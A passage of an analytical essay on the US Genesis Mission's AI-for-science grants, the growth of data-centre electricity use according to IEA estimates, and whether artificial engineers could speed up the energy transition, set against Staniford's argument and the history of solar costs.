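The US government has adopted a version of the argument as policy. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI models, supercomputers and government data. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Darío Gil, who runs the programme, applies that goal to the whole $1 trillion the country spends on research and development each year.

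Doubling productivity in ten years requires gains of about 7% a year. This is modest compared with the claims for a country of geniuses, and in Jones's model of research budgets, machines could achieve it without replacing most researchers. Progress will be difficult to measure because Gil and the heads of the national laboratories declined to define success by any single achievement, and economists have no agreed unit of scientific output. In 2035, supporters and critics may therefore look at the same record and disagree about whether productivity doubled.

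The department began with 26 challenges and later expanded the list to 33. They include challenges in energy, health, national security and space. In March 2026 it offered $293 million for work on 21 of them and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. By October it had 297 projects at 369 institutions.

Most of the larger grants are very recent. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists what the October awards pay for. CFS will build a digital twin, a simulation that engineers use alongside the real machine, of a fusion machine. Another group will map and manage underground heat for geothermal power, and a third will look for ways to extract rare-earth elements from American sources. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) also announced six smaller projects.

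The first-year milestones at the top of the department's fact sheet are the projects themselves, $2.5 billion in computing and AI tools from industry, and a new supercomputer called Lux. All are inputs to research. It would be unfair to expect a better reactor or battery from grants made two months ago, but we can't judge from these inputs whether the argument behind the programme is right.

The programme's experience suggests that money is scarcer than ideas. It funded about one project for every 17 submissions, although some of the rejected submissions were no doubt poor. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Gil said that a lack of funding was limiting the programme. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft allowed about $468 million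 for Genesis. Gil also disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If those reports were true, the country would be funding more analysis by cutting some of the experiments that analysis depends on.

### The electricity that AI uses

AI that helps to supply energy also consumes it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres, including those that don't run AI, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Electricity use by those built mainly for AI grew by 50%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts global consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

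The agency's report on AI and energy projected 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its November outlook raised this to 1,000, with AI centres responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment are already holding the forecast down.

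More efficient AI hasn't stopped this growth. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people keep moving to tasks that need more energy. An agent's work can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer.

In 2030, data centres will use about 515 terawatt-hours more electricity than in 2025. The table shows what would offset that increase, assuming the power stations run 90% of the time.

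| Way to offset 515 TWh a year | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Fusion plants the size of ARC | 163 |
| Fission reactors of 1,000 megawatts | 65 |
| Growth in the world's solar output | about 10 months' worth |
| Energy savings that the agency thinks AI could bring by 2035 | 14% |

New fusion plants won't do it by 2030, since the first is due after that, and nobody could build 65 large reactors in time. Solar power could do it. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 terawatt-hours each year, with more than 600 of them from solar panels. But total demand is rising by about the same amount. Data centres account for roughly a tenth of that rise, and without them the new solar and wind farms could replace more coal and gas.

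The last row looks the most encouraging. The agency thinks that well-documented uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save more than 13 exajoules (3,600 terawatt-hours) of energy by 2035, or 3% of the energy used by the world's consumers. Even a seventh of that saving would exceed the growth in data centres' energy use to 2030.

The estimated 3% saving depends on companies overcoming the barriers to using AI, and much of it would be in fuel rather than electricity. A more efficient cement works in India doesn't free any capacity on the grid in Northern Virginia, where planned data centres would need far more power than the grid can now supply. AI may also make people richer, which would lead them to use more energy. The agency estimates that this could raise world demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the whole saving.

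The artificial engineers themselves, however, would use little electricity. At the median estimate of 46 watts each, a million of them would use 0.4 terawatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of what data centres used in 2025. Nearly all of the data centres' electricity goes to other computing, much of which would exist whether or not anyone put AI to work on energy. If the engineers brought forward one ARC-sized plant by two months, the plant would generate more in those two months than they used in a year.

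### Whether energy is short of ideas

The hopeful case rests on problems such as shaping a plasma, formulating a catalyst and managing the flow of power through a network. Each has far too many possibilities for people to explore, and an instrument or a reliable simulator can score every attempt. AI has already beaten the older methods on such problems, sometimes with rather small models. Agents that can also write the simulators and choose the experiments should be able to go further.

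Staniford's 2010 essay on Resilience remains the best statement of the opposite view, that the alternatives to fossil fuels already work and need only a serious effort. He also explained why societies might not make that effort. When oil runs short, its price rises and everybody starts to use less, but someone who burns coal pays nothing for the warming it causes decades later. Better engineering doesn't remove that problem, though a carbon tax might.

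Large systems are also slow to change. Suppose an AI team designs a perfect heat pump tomorrow. If heating systems last 20 years and people replace them only when they break, half of all homes will still have the old kind ten years from now.

The history of solar power since 2010 partly supports Staniford. The world is now deploying it on a vast scale, and the cells are still based on silicon, as they were when he wrote. But solar panels cost about $2 per watt then and little more than $0.10 per watt by 2024. Engineers achieved this with thousands of small improvements to cells, machines and factories. So even a technology that already worked gained a great deal from more thought, and the lower price made up for much of the missing political effort.

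A large part of that thought depended on production. Manufacturers learned which improvements worked by making solar panels, and the price fell by roughly a fifth each time the total number made doubled. Artificial engineers could speed up this learning by getting more out of each factory's data, but they would still need the factories. There is also less left to save on the panel itself, which in many countries is now a small part of the price of a rooftop system. Most of the rest goes on installation, permits, wiring and finding customers. Agents could handle the paperwork and some of the selling, but people would still have to install the panels.
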